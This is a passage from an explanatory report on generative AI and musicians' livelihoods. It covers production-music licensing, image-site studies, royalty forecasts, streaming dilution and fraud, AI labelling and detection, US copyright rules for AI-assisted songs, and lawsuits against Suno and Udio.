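*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reviews several studies of freelance sites for work other than music. In one, postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with more manual jobs, and postings for image creation fell by 17%. In another, artists' employment and earnings on a freelance site fell after image generators appeared, even for highly rated freelancers. A third study found the sharpest declines in short-term jobs. It also found that where AI complements the work, as in machine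 learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

If music follows the same pattern, demo players are in a poor position, because demos are short jobs that often go to people still building a reputation. Sessions for released recordings are more like the skilled, complementary work. This is an inference from studies of other trades, none of which covered musicians.

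### Production music

Generated music competes most directly with human work in production music, because the buyer, unlike a fan who buys a ticket to see a band, does not need a particular performer. A video editor who searches a library for "hopeful acoustic guitar, 60 seconds" may find hundreds of suitable tracks and will probably never learn who played on the one they choose.

The American Dollar, the instrumental duo of John Emanuele and Richard Cupolo, has licensed and streamed its recordings for some twenty years. In May 2026 the duo's company sued Suno in New York. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media*, the complaint alleges that the duo's licensing revenue has fallen by nearly 80% since Suno's launch, with "a clear line of demarcation" at that date. Past licensees include Apple, Sony, PBS and Activision, which used the duo's music for a Spider-Man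 game.

This is an allegation by people seeking damages. It is plausible, since users can request cinematic instrumental music with a text prompt, but the timing alone can't establish the cause. Suno opened to the public in 2023, when strikes by Hollywood writers and actors halted much American film and television production. The strikes would explain a temporary drop in income better than a lasting one. Licensing income is also uneven for a two-person act, because one large game or advertising deal can make the following year look worse by comparison.

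Emanuele also subscribed to Suno and asked it for songs that sounded like particular tracks by the duo. The complaint describes close similarities and uses them to argue that Suno trained on the recordings, a copyright question covered in a later section. On income, the test shows at most that a customer could get something similar from Suno. Former licensees could give stronger evidence by saying what music they now use in their videos and what they pay for it.

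Berklee's *In Sync* (2026) gives some idea of where such customers go. The survey, supported by Adobe, which sells video-editing software and generative AI tools, covers 1,003 American video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors, who choose music for productions. Of these, 32.7% had published something with AI-generated music as the final track. This is higher than the 19% in the last section who named generative AI as a way of finding music, perhaps because it includes people who have done it only once. The track may have replaced a paid licence, a free track or the respondent's own playing.

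The sample isn't typical of video editors, because 92.2% said they put their own original music into videos in some form, and ordinary customers of a music library are unlikely to have any. The survey also found that 83.7% had at some time chosen a trending sound first and built a video around it. Generated music can't easily replace a trending sound, which is useful because viewers already know it.

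### What happened to people who sell pictures

The closest causal evidence comes from image sites, because image generators reached the public before full-song generators and the sites keep detailed records. Three studies use the same difference-in-differences approach as Makridis, but with a precise starting date and a count of what people uploaded or sold. Goldberg and Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), a Marketing Science Institute working paper, covers a large stock-image site. Kim, Jin and Lee's *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026) covers Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* (2024) covers the art site DeviantArt.

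| Site | More exposed group | Comparison group | Main result for people not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock images | Search terms where the site allowed AI images | Brand names, where it banned them | Sales down 32%, active sellers down 22% |
| Pixiv | Illustrators | Comic artists | Uploads down about 10–11% |
| DeviantArt | Digital artists | Makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts | Uploads down 21% |

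The stock-image study is the most relevant to production music, because businesses find both stock images and library tracks by keyword and use them in their own work. The site announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled AI images and began doing so about six months later, but it did not allow AI images showing real brands. Goldberg and Lam followed 1,841 search terms, 395 of them brand names, and treated each as a small market. They counted an image as sold if anyone had ever bought it.

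The estimates are on a logarithmic scale. The coefficient for sales of non-AI images is −0.379, which converts to a fall of 32% (e^−0.379 ≈ 0.68). For all images it is 0.390, which converts to a rise of 48%, though Goldberg and Lam report 39%. The market therefore grew while people who made images without AI lost sales.

These figures suggest that roughly 40% to 45% of AI image sales displaced a human sale and the rest were new. For every 100 images a market sold before the change, it sold 139 to 148 afterwards. Of these, 71 to 80 were AI images and 68 were made without AI, 32 fewer than before. The remaining non-AI sellers also sold about 12% less each on average, because non-AI sales fell to 68% of their earlier level while the number of non-AI sellers fell only to 78%.

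Non-AI sales fell by about 13% in the six months after the announcement, before AI images arrived, apparently because artists had already started to upload less or leave. Small, specialised markets attracted proportionally more AI images than large ones, so writing in a niche genre such as Balkan brass may not protect a composer. Fewer non-AI artists left markets for pictures of people. The site requires a signed release from anyone shown, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this helped human-made images stand apart. A singer's voice might offer similar protection if libraries required a release for it, but an anonymous guitar part is harder to tie to a person.

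Prices on the site were fixed, so this study could not detect a price cut, but music libraries can lower their prices. If a composer sold 32% fewer tracks and the price also fell by 20%, income would drop by 46%, because 0.68 × 0.80 = 0.54.

Like brand-name images, music that people want because they recognise it should be much safer from AI replacement than music that only has to fit its setting. A video maker who needs a trending song can't use an invented one, just as a customer who needs a picture of a real Starbucks can't use an invented café.

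After NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022, AI-generated work rose to 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv by November, compared with 4% of comics, because the software could not yet draw the same character consistently from panel to panel. Illustrators who linked mainly to paid work cut their uploads by 14.3%, against 9.4% for the others, though this gap is only marginally significant for total uploads. New illustrations also attracted fewer bookmarks, the site's main sign of viewer interest. Illustrators who drew characters from franchises that AI users favoured cut back more, and some of the most exposed spread their work over more franchises.

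On Pixiv, under 0.5% of established artists posted mostly AI images after the launch, and newcomers produced almost 90% of all AI-generated content. Illustrators who joined as AI users uploaded about 15 images a month, while established illustrators uploaded 1.6. At least on Pixiv, most of the people whose output rose were not the people whose work the software competed with. Musicians seem to be adopting AI far more widely, but the surveys in the last section count noise removal and stem splitting as AI use, while the Pixiv figure leaves out artists who use AI for a first sketch.

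Lin's study shows why uploads are a poor measure of income. DeviantArt launched its own image generator, DreamUp, in November 2022 and at first included every artwork on the site in the training data by default. Digital artists who did not use AI then posted 21% fewer works there. But among the 1,467 artists who also posted on Instagram, digital artists posted no less on Instagram than craft artists did. They seem to have kept making art but posted less of it on a site they distrusted.

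Lin also found no sign that AI images drew viewers away from human artists, which conflicts with the Pixiv result. Lin followed artists whose work DeviantArt had featured, while Kim and colleagues used every post on Pixiv. The Pixiv evidence for competition is stronger, because a general protest against AI would not explain why uploads fell most where AI images were most common. Neither study measured what artists earned.

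Some commissioned music may have the same protection that comic artists had. A game composer often has to bring back one theme in a battle, a love scene and the closing credits, and a generator that produces a new tune each time can't do that. The protection lasts only as long as generators have this weakness, and newer music tools can already rework an uploaded melody or change one section of a song, as the first section described.

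A photograph or drawing also usually has one maker, whereas a library track may involve a composer, a guitarist and a mixing engineer. If composers respond to cheap competition by replacing the guitarist with software, the number of human sellers could hold steady while the hired players lose their work. None of the three image studies could have detected such a loss. However, musicians have an income from live performance that most stock photographers lack.

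### Forecasts of lost royalties

Two forecasts, both commissioned by collecting societies, have shaped the political debate. In both, about a quarter of creators' revenue is at risk. In January 2024 GEMA and SACEM published Goldmedia's study, which drew on market analysis, expert interviews and the member survey mentioned in the last section. According to GEMA, 27% of creators' revenue is at risk in the medium term, with a cumulative loss of €2.7 billion for the two societies' members by 2028.

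In December 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of such societies, followed with a worldwide figure. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) puts 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. The underlying report, PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), sets out how the consultancy reached it:

1. Divide the royalties that societies collect into segments, such as streaming and background music.
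2. Project each segment to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist.
3. Estimate what share of each segment fully AI-generated music will replace.
4. Add up the losses, which come to €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years.

The forecast depends on the third step. PMP Strategy based its estimates on market data, about 50 interviews and workshops with collecting societies, and it checked its assumptions with CISAC. The estimates are informed judgments by people in the industry, many of whom want governments to act. The two forecasts only weakly confirm each other, because both consultancies worked for collecting societies and relied partly on expert opinion.

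The scope is also narrow. For music, the calculation of losses covers only royalties that societies collect, so it excludes the guitarist's session fees. PMP Strategy left out voice cloning, which it considered mainly a matter of performers' rights, and did not try to estimate what AI tools contribute to music that people make. The result would therefore not include any extra royalties from the songwriter's 15 additional demos.

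The forecast loss is a shortfall against a world without AI, which is easy to mistake for a fall from today's level. CISAC (2025) reports that music creators' royalties rose by 7.2% in 2024 to a record €12.59 billion. Suppose they would have kept growing at that rate, and that the losses rise evenly to €4 billion:

| Year | Royalties without AI | Loss to AI | Royalties left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €12.6bn | €0bn | €12.6bn |
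| 2025 | €13.5bn | €1bn | €12.5bn |
| 2026 | €14.5bn | €2bn | €12.5bn |
| 2027 | €15.5bn | €3bn | €12.5bn |
| 2028 | €16.6bn | €4bn | €12.6bn |

This reconstruction matches both published figures, since the losses add up to €10 billion and €4 billion is 24% of €16.6 billion. On these assumptions, the forecast amounts to four years without growth. That would still hurt songwriters, because prices rise and more of them share the money each year.

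Schlinger (2026) reports in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* that royalty collections rose by a little over 11% in CISAC's latest annual figures, to another record. The figure covers creators of all kinds, though most of the money comes from music, and it was inflated by a special factor at the MLC, which collects streaming royalties for songwriters in the US. Even allowing for that, the rise fits poorly with an early and steady loss from AI. Losses could still come later, and nobody can observe how much royalties would have grown without AI. Collecting societies also divide royalties according to each work's share, so the total can grow while generated songs take some of it from human songwriters, which the next section examines.

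The study's forecasts can also be checked against AI companies' revenue. According to a copy of its summary, the study forecasts that generative music services will earn €4 billion in 2028. By February 2026 Suno reported annual recurring revenue of $300 million from two million paying subscribers, or about $150 a year each. That was less than a tenth of the forecast, though Suno is only one company. The volume of music has grown faster. PMP Strategy put Suno's output at about 860,000 tracks a day in July 2024, and The American Dollar's complaint cites a company estimate of 7 million.

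PMP Strategy's most alarming forecast for composers of production music is that AI-generated music will account for around 60% of music libraries' revenue in 2028. Total royalties can't be used to test this, because much of a library's income comes from licence fees that never pass through a collecting society. The stock-image study makes the forecast more plausible because, by the rough calculation above, AI images made up about half of sales within roughly a year of their arrival.

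If generated music took 60% of library revenue, human composers would not necessarily lose 60% of their library income, because cheap generated music may also bring in new customers. If total library revenue stayed at 100, their income would fall from 100 to 40, but if the total grew to 150, they would earn 60. They would keep their old income only if the total grew to 250.

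## Competition from generated songs on streaming services

A streaming service shares out its revenue according to what people play. In ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago, three German economists estimate that about 70% goes to artists and their labels. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide this money pro rata, according to LAist's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*:

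artist's payment = royalty pool × (artist's counted streams / all counted streams)

If the pool for a month is $1 million and listeners play 250 million songs, a band with 2.5 million plays has 1% of the total and earns $10,000, before its label or distributor takes a cut. Even if a subscriber plays only this band, their money goes into the common pool and helps to pay for songs they have never heard. Every additional play of any track lowers the rate for all the others. In February 2026 several artists' rights groups complained in an open letter, "Say No To Suno", that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists".

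### Many uploads, few plays

The French service Deezer publishes unusually detailed figures because it has run its own detector for AI-generated music since the start of 2025. The table combines Deezer's announcements with two news reports, Michigan Public (2025) and The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

| Date | Fully generated tracks a day | Share of daily uploads |
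|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | – |
| August 2025 | Nearly 30,000 | About 20% |
| April 2026 | About 75,000 | About 44% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

People rarely play generated tracks on Deezer. The tracks account for 1–3% of streams, the same range as in April, according to Deezer's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload tracks and have software play them to collect royalties. Generators make this harder to spot because the plays can be spread over thousands of songs, none of which looks suspiciously popular. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on manipulated plays. Since July 2026 it has also been deleting generated tracks that are used for fraud or that nobody has played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt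 AI-zenéket*.

Apple Music's figures are similar. Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, reports that fully generated music makes up more than a third of the service's monthly uploads and less than 0.5% of listening. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, reports that Spotify has kept 50 million "AI slop" tracks out of its recommendations and deleted 75 million others. Spotify's figures count tracks, so they can't be compared with Deezer's and Apple's shares of listening.

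Generated songs account for half of uploads but only 2% of streams, partly because all new uploads compete with decades of older recordings. Most new songs by human musicians also get very few plays. Comparing only tracks uploaded in the same month would be fairer, but neither company's figures allow this.

Deezer's low share might also result from its own policy of removing generated tracks from recommendations and editorial playlists. Recommendations can matter a great deal. The Velvet Sundown, a generated rock band that posed as human, gained millions of Spotify streams within weeks in 2025, and its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). But Apple's share is even lower, and 凤凰网's *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026) reports that Apple labels generated tracks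 without hiding or demoting them, so keeping tracks out of recommendations is probably not the whole explanation.

### What the dilution costs

Suppose generated tracks have 2% of all streams and the service removes 85% of those as fraud. Of every 1,000 streams, 980 are of human artists' music and 20 are of generated tracks. The service removes 17 of the 20, which leaves 983 counted streams, and 3 of the 983 are generated. Human artists lose 3/983 of the pool, or about 0.3%. In general, if *g* is the generated share of all streams and *r* is the fraction of those that the service removes,

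loss to human artists = *g*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *gr*)

A band that would have earned $10,000 loses about $30. If the service removes nothing, the loss is 2%, or $200.

| Generated share of all streams | Loss on $10,000, none removed | Half removed | 85% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (just above Apple's figure) | $50 | $25 | $8 |
| 1% | $100 | $50 | $15 |
| 2% | $200 | $101 | $31 |
| 3% | $300 | $152 | $46 |
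| 10% (hypothetical) | $1,000 | $526 | $164 |

These sums are small for one band and far below the forecast in the last section, in which the loss across all royalties would be about 14% by 2026 if it grew evenly. But that forecast covers much more than streaming, and most of the losses in it are still to come. At present, removing fraud matters more to musicians than how many tracks people upload.

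The example assumes the pool stays the same size. Subscriptions pay for most of it, so it would grow if generated music attracted new subscribers and shrink if annoyed listeners left. The 85% is Deezer's upper figure for one year, and a service worse at catching fraud would be closer to the left of the table.

The example also assumes that every play counts equally. The three economists write that one song with a million streams is worth the same as a million songs with one stream each. That is true under the formula, but some services have different rules. Since 2024, Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous year, and Deezer gives extra weight to plays of artists with a regular audience. Both rules make mass uploading less profitable.

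Finally, all the money paid for generated songs counts as lost to human artists in the example, but a person usually receives it. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a Mississippi poet, uses Suno to turn her words into R&B songs and releases them as Xania Monet. Monet had about 117 million US streams by late February 2026, according to *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026), a report from the data company Luminate. At the example's rate of $0.004 a play, those streams would earn about $470,000 before anyone else's cut.

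### Sleep playlists and impersonators

Fraudulent plays that go undetected reduce every artist's per-stream rate by the same percentage. A real listener who plays a generated song usually plays it instead of another song, so the loss falls mostly on musicians who make similar music.

Functional music, which people put on to sleep, study or relax, is the most exposed to this competition. A listener who starts a piano playlist at bedtime rarely knows who is playing and won't notice a substitution. The German law firm SKW Schwarz expects machines to serve such uses better than people do, though it gives no data. Streaming services also have a motive to substitute generated music, because, as the economists point out in ProMarket, a platform could raise its own share of revenue by generating music itself. A sleep playlist would be an easy place to put it.

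Generated songs could reduce income from some types of music much more than others. Suppose that 30 of every 10,000 counted streams are of generated songs, as in the example with fraud removed, and that 500 of the 10,000 are of sleep and study music, including half of the generated ones. Generated tracks then get 15 of those 500 streams, or 3%, and a pianist who would have earned $10,000 from sleep music loses $300. The other 15 generated streams are spread over the remaining 9,500, so a rock band with the same income loses about $16. The sleep and study music's shares of all streams and of generated streams are invented, and no service has published these figures by type of music.

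When an AI-generated song impersonates a musician, the loss falls on that one person, and an artist with a few thousand listeners could lose far more to one convincing fake than to dilution. The North Carolina folk musician Murphy Campbell found AI-cloned covers of her songs on her own Spotify profile, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. Sony Music has asked streaming services to take down more than 135,000 songs that fraudsters made with AI to impersonate its artists. Spotify now lets artists approve releases before they appear on their profiles.

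### What listeners do when they know

Listeners mostly can't tell generated songs from human-made ones. In a 2025 survey for Deezer by the polling firm Ipsos, 97% of people failed a blind test with two generated songs and one human-made song. If they had to classify all three correctly, one person in eight would have passed by guessing at random. Only 3% passed, so people probably tended to mistake the generated songs for human-made ones.

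Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, tested whether knowing that music is AI-generated affects what German-speaking listeners think of it. They surveyed 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021, before most had encountered generative AI, and found no clear rejection of AI-composed music. In 2024 they played electronic dance music to 425 people and told only some of them that it was AI-generated. Being told did not lower their ratings of the songs or the playlists, with or without vocals.

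Their largest experiment, also in 2024, included 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music. It varied whether a song was human-made or generated and whether listeners were told which. It also measured how much people would pay to hear the song, which is harder to inflate out of politeness than a rating.

| | Listeners not told | Listeners told it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Slight preference for the generated songs | Lower |
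| Willingness to pay | About the same for both | Lower |

Pop listeners account for most of the drop. That fits the 2024 result for dance music, a genre whose fans have long been used to anonymous producers and synthetic sound. It also suggests that a label would do more to protect pop singers than techno producers.

Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, used some false labels, which separated the effect of the label from that of the music more cleanly. They measured whether 399 American adults imagined a story while listening, and how engaging it was. First, 99 people heard six one-minute classical pieces, all by human composers, and guessed whether a person or a computer had written each one. The more confident they were that a person had written a piece, the more likely they were to imagine a story. But the cause could run the other way, since a piece that suggests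 a story may seem more human.

Wu and Holmes gave 300 people eight piano clips, four by human composers and four from AIVA, a program that composes music. Each clip carried the label "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and half the labels were wrong.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clips for which people imagined a story | 57% | 50% |
| How engaging the story was, from 1 to 6 | 3.42 | 3.23 |

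The actual composer made no significant difference to either result. The label's effect is real but small, since the gap in engagement is about a sixth of the usual spread between people. Two earlier experiments that used longer descriptions instead of labels pointed the same way but were too small to be conclusive. The clips were computer-rendered piano, with no human performer or singer, so the study can't show how a label would affect someone listening to a favourite band.

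All these measures are weak evidence of how labels affect musicians' income. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so being willing to pay less for a song doesn't reduce its royalty unless they skip it. Someone who lets a labelled song play in the background, imagining nothing, generates the same payment as a devoted fan. Labels can redirect money only if they change what people play, and none of these experiments tracked listening on a real service.

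Attitudes are moving against generated music, at least in the United States. Schomer reports that in May 2025, the share of consumers who were less interested in a song because it used generative AI was 13 percentage points larger than the share who were more interested. In November, the gap was 20 points.

### What a label means for a musician who used AI for one part

Suppose the guitarist from the earlier sections releases the 12-bar blues under their own name, with real guitar and a generated bass line. Whether they must disclose the bass depends on the service.

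In March 2026, Apple Music introduced four tags for disclosing AI use in the track (the sound recording), the composition, the artwork and the video. Its August email to record labels and distributors made the tags compulsory wherever AI created "a material portion" of the content, and listeners will see a "Made With AI" label later this year, as Alston reports. The composition tag also covers lyrics, according to PPC Land's *Apple Music's new AI tags put the honesty burden on labels*. Using AI tools at some point in the process isn't enough to require a tag, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*. The label or distributor has to decide whether a particular part, such as a generated bass line, is material.

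Spotify's labelling focuses mainly on the artist's identity. Since mid-September it has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose name and pictures appear to present a photorealistic person who doesn't exist. Spotify leaves badged artists out of its recommendations by default, though people who follow them may still get their songs. Artists can declare themselves AI personas, and Spotify's reviewers also apply badges, which artists can appeal. The badge doesn't depend on how the music was made, which artists can describe voluntarily in "AI Credits". Someone who releases a fully generated album under their real name and photograph therefore gets no badge, while a guitarist who plays every note but uses an invented face might get one.

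Deezer relies on its detector and tags only fully generated music. By the end of 2026, its users will be able to exclude such music from search results. TIDAL is moving to ban fully generated music, according to *Spotify Gives Artists More Control Over AI Impersonation* (White, 2026).

The table applies these rules to five releases. The entries are inferences from the published rules, and the services may judge particular cases differently.

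| Release | Apple Music | Spotify | Deezer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real playing, with AI noise removal and mastering | Probably no tag | No badge, credit optional | Probably no tag |
| Real guitar, generated bass | Track tag if the bass is material | No badge, credit optional | Not fully generated, but the detector decides |
| Generated bass line, replayed by a bassist | Composition tag if material | No badge, credit optional | No generated sound to detect |
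| A generator's cover of the guitarist's own recording | Track tag | No badge, credit optional | Probably tagged |
| Generated song by an invented, photorealistic singer | Track tag, probably composition tag | Badge, no recommendations by default | Tagged, no recommendations |

Apple's visible label could describe both the generated bass and the invented singer with the same three words, but listeners distinguish between them. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* of 9,000 people in eight countries (Wendel, 2026), 54% find it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accept AI for producing, mixing or mastering. In Schomer's US figures, 29% are comfortable with generated instrumentals and 42% uncomfortable, compared with 24% and 49% for a song performed by an AI voice. The music industry is developing separate "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted"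 labels, which would let the guitarist disclose his use of AI with less of a penalty.

How much lower is unknown, because Wu and Holmes's label named either a person or AI as the composer, and they leave human-AI collaboration to future research. Until someone tests a label such as "bass generated with AI", a musician has to weigh an uncertain loss of listeners against the risk of being found out. Voluntary credits also give musicians who say nothing an advantage over those who disclose. The EU AI Act's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, don't remove that advantage. According to the economists in ProMarket, AI can still supply lyrics or a backing without a label if a person keeps final oversight.

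### How detectors handle mixed tracks

Deezer's detector looks for signatures that generators leave in the sound. In 2025 its head of research, Manuel Moussallam, and his team acknowledged that the tool recognised songs only from certain generators and that people could get around it. Deezer now reports that the detector covers Suno, Udio and Riffusion, can learn to recognise others from examples, and has become better at detecting songs from generators it wasn't trained on.

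Deezer's October announcement doesn't mention tracks that mix generated and recorded parts. The signatures probably come from the decoder, which produces the final sound. If so, a cover from a full-song generator should look fully generated even if a guitarist played the original melody and rhythm, because all of its audio passes through the decoder. In a mix with one generated bass line, real guitar would likely cover much of the signature, and detection would depend on the bass's volume and Deezer's threshold. Having a bassist replay the line would remove the signature completely. The detector therefore responds to how the sound was produced, while listeners who want to know about AI may care more about who wrote and played the music.

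Wrongly flagging human-made music as AI-generated matters more to working musicians than missing generated tracks. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports Deezer's statement that it filters out 99.9% of AI-made music, but that figure doesn't measure how often the detector flags human-made tracks. If about 90,000 human-made tracks arrive on a busy day and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, it mislabels 90 tracks that day, or nine if it wrongly flags one in 10,000.

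The false alarm rate also affects one of Deezer's most quoted findings. Deezer found at least one fully generated track in the playlists of nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, while 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. In a library of 1,000 human-made songs, a detector that wrongly flags one song in 1,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 10%. The 57% is good evidence of how far generated music has spread only if Deezer's error rate is close to one in 10,000.

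If Deezer wrongly flags a musician's work as AI-generated, it stops recommending the music and adds a label that puts some listeners off. Under a ban like TIDAL's, the same mistake could get the release removed, so a musician who records with AI tools has good reason to keep the original takes and session files.

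## Ownership, consent and contracts

A musician can use original takes to dispute a mistaken AI label, and the same takes show what the musician owns. In the United States, a recorded song carries two copyrights, one in the composition (melody, harmony and lyrics) and one in the sound recording. A guitarist who uses AI for part of a song may hold both, one or neither, depending on what the software contributed.

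### Who owns a song that software helped to make

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights, states in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that only a human can be an author and that copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. The Office regards a text prompt as a set of instructions that conveys ideas, much like detailed directions to a portrait painter. Giving those directions doesn't make someone the author of the portrait, because the painter decides how to carry them out.

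The US Copyright Office asked a chatbot for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt specified the weather, lens and lighting, but the software determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and put the newspaper in a human hand. A user who types "upbeat indie rock, 90 seconds" leaves far more to the software, including every note.

Some commenters on the U.S. Copyright Office's plans argued that a user who revises a prompt until the result is right works like a painter who keeps adding paint. The Authors Guild compared revising prompts to spinning a roulette wheel. The Office sided with the Guild, reasoning that each new prompt gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them, and that copyright doesn't reward effort. Jason Allen is challenging this position in court. According to Mondaq's *When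 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image that won first place at the Colorado State Fair, and he compares the software to a camera. The Office refused to register the image and, in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), asked the judge in January to rule for it without a trial.

A musician who supplies a recording has a stronger claim to copyright. The Office's decisions on two pictures show what it will protect. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask and roses by hand and had software turn the drawing into a realistic image. The Office registered only what was visibly Kashtanova's, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. Another applicant had software repaint a photograph in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result because the photograph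 was no longer clearly recognisable in it.

The closest musical case is Randy Travis's "Where That Came From". Travis, a country singer, has limited speech because of health problems. A production team recorded another singer in a studio and used AI to make the voice sound like Travis's, a use of the timbre transfer described earlier. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the song, and its *A.I., Art, and Copyright* (2025) presents it as a good example of AI assisting a human performance.

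Suppose the saxophonist from the section on transforming recordings wrote the four-bar phrase and turns it into a cello line. At a low noise level, the melody and much of the playing remain audible, so the result should count as partly the saxophonist's work, as Kashtanova's picture did. At a middle level, the melody survives but most of the performance does not, so the saxophonist could claim the composition but would have a weak claim to the new recording. At a high level, the result resembles the repainted photograph. These are inferences, because the Office has published no such test for audio. In every case, the saxophonist still owns the original take and can register it separately.

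A guitarist who adds a generated bass line owns the guitar part and the recording of it, but not the bass. Copyright can also protect a creative selection and arrangement of material that nobody owns. However, the US Copyright Office generally doesn't accept a selection of only two or three elements, so one guitar and one bass are unlikely to qualify. Someone could split the bass from the released track and use it without infringing the guitarist's copyright. If a bassist replays the line, the new recording contains a human performance, but another band could still play the same notes.

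| How the song was made | Composition | Sound recording | What to exclude when registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt only | Lyrics, if the user wrote them | Probably nothing | The music and all the sound |
| Musician's own tune and playing, with a new timbre | The tune | The playing that is still audible | The generated sound |
| Full-song generator's cover of the musician's upload | The tune, if recognisable | Little or nothing in the cover, everything in the original take | The new arrangement and sound |
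| Guitar with generated bass | The guitar part | The guitar performance | The bass line and its sound |

An applicant for US copyright registration has to disclose any AI material that is more than trivial and briefly describe the human contribution. By spring 2025 the US Copyright Office had registered more than a thousand works on this basis. Registration isn't compulsory, but American owners need it, or a formal refusal, before they can sue for infringement.

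The entries for full-song generators could improve, because the Office accepts that tools for regenerating or placing individual elements can give a user enough control, and it decides case by case. A user who builds a song in Suno Studio by cutting and rearranging dozens of generated stems may own the arrangement. The poet behind Xania Monet, the generated singer from the last section, owns the words she wrote but, on the Office's reasoning, probably not the music that Suno set them to.

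Owning the music matters much more to a songwriter than to a video editor who puts it under a clip, because a publisher or advertiser who wants exclusive rights can't buy them from someone who doesn't have them. A songwriter who doesn't own the generated music can still be liable for it. Musicologize's *You Wrote the Lyrics and the AI Wrote the Music. Now What?* points out that the Copyright Office's rule covers what a writer owns, not what the writer might owe if the generated tune resembles someone else's song.

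Copyright rules for AI-generated work differ outside the United States. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user as the author of an image made with Stable Diffusion, because more than 150 prompts and later adjustments reflected the user's own choices. A song prompted in a similar way might get protection in China that the US Copyright Office would refuse, though the ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts. An older provision of British law covers computer-generated works with no human author and gives 50 years of protection to the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". For a prompted song, that could be the user or the company that runs the generator. As of January 2025, no British court had applied the provision to AI. Most EU member states told the Council in 2024 that they required significant human input for copyright protection.

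### Agreeing to train a model

These rules concern the output. A musician may also have an interest in a model because someone used their recordings to build it.

Jordan Rudess's recordings for the jam_bot are the simplest case of consent, because he made them for that purpose. But the model had already been trained on other people's music, and his consent covers only the later training on his own recordings. Many performance-based tools have a similar history. The accompaniment system SingSong, for example, was trained on a million songs.

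A licensed catalogue involves more people and less direct consent. The company behind Moises, for example, trained its Moises Studio tools on licensed data, according to McEvoy's *Guilt-free AI?* (2026). "Licensed" means that whoever controls the recordings agreed. For library music, that may be a company that bought the tracks outright years ago, and the composer may have no say and receive no money.

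The Production Music Association (PMA), a trade body for music libraries and composers, advises its members to be wary even when AI companies ask permission to train on their music. The PMA's *AI Training Licenses* argues that a film licence covers one use, whereas a training licence permanently enables a machine to make similar music. The PMA says typical offers include perpetual rights, low pay and no share of later income. It recommends that members who sign anyway demand continuing revenue, limits on style, and a ban on outputs that compete with production music.

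A composer who refuses to license music for AI training can still lose income to the finished model. Suppose an AI company offers $1,000 to train on a catalogue that earns $10,000 a year, and the model will cut those earnings by 5%. The composer loses $500 a year, so the fee covers two years of losses. If the composer refuses but a thousand others accept, the model will be almost as good, and the composer loses $500 a year without the fee. Each composer does better by signing, although all of them might do better if nobody signed. A licence that banned competing outputs would remove the harm, but a company building a music generator would have little reason to pay for one.

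Suno built its early models without asking permission. It admitted in court that the training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). Ron Gubitz of the Music Artists Coalition, an advocacy group, told NPR that artists aren't against AI but want clarity, consent and compensation.

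### Settlements and lawsuits

The three major labels sued Suno and Udio together in June 2024, but the labels' interests have since diverged. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later. Sony has settled with neither. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno now trains on licensed music under its Warner deal.

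Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). No court has ruled on that claim.

| Who is suing | Whom | What about | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony | Suno, since June 2024 | 560 recordings | Motions that could decide the case are due on 22 June 2027 |
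| Universal and Sony | Suno, since September 2026 | 60,202 more recordings | Suno asked on 30 October for a pause |
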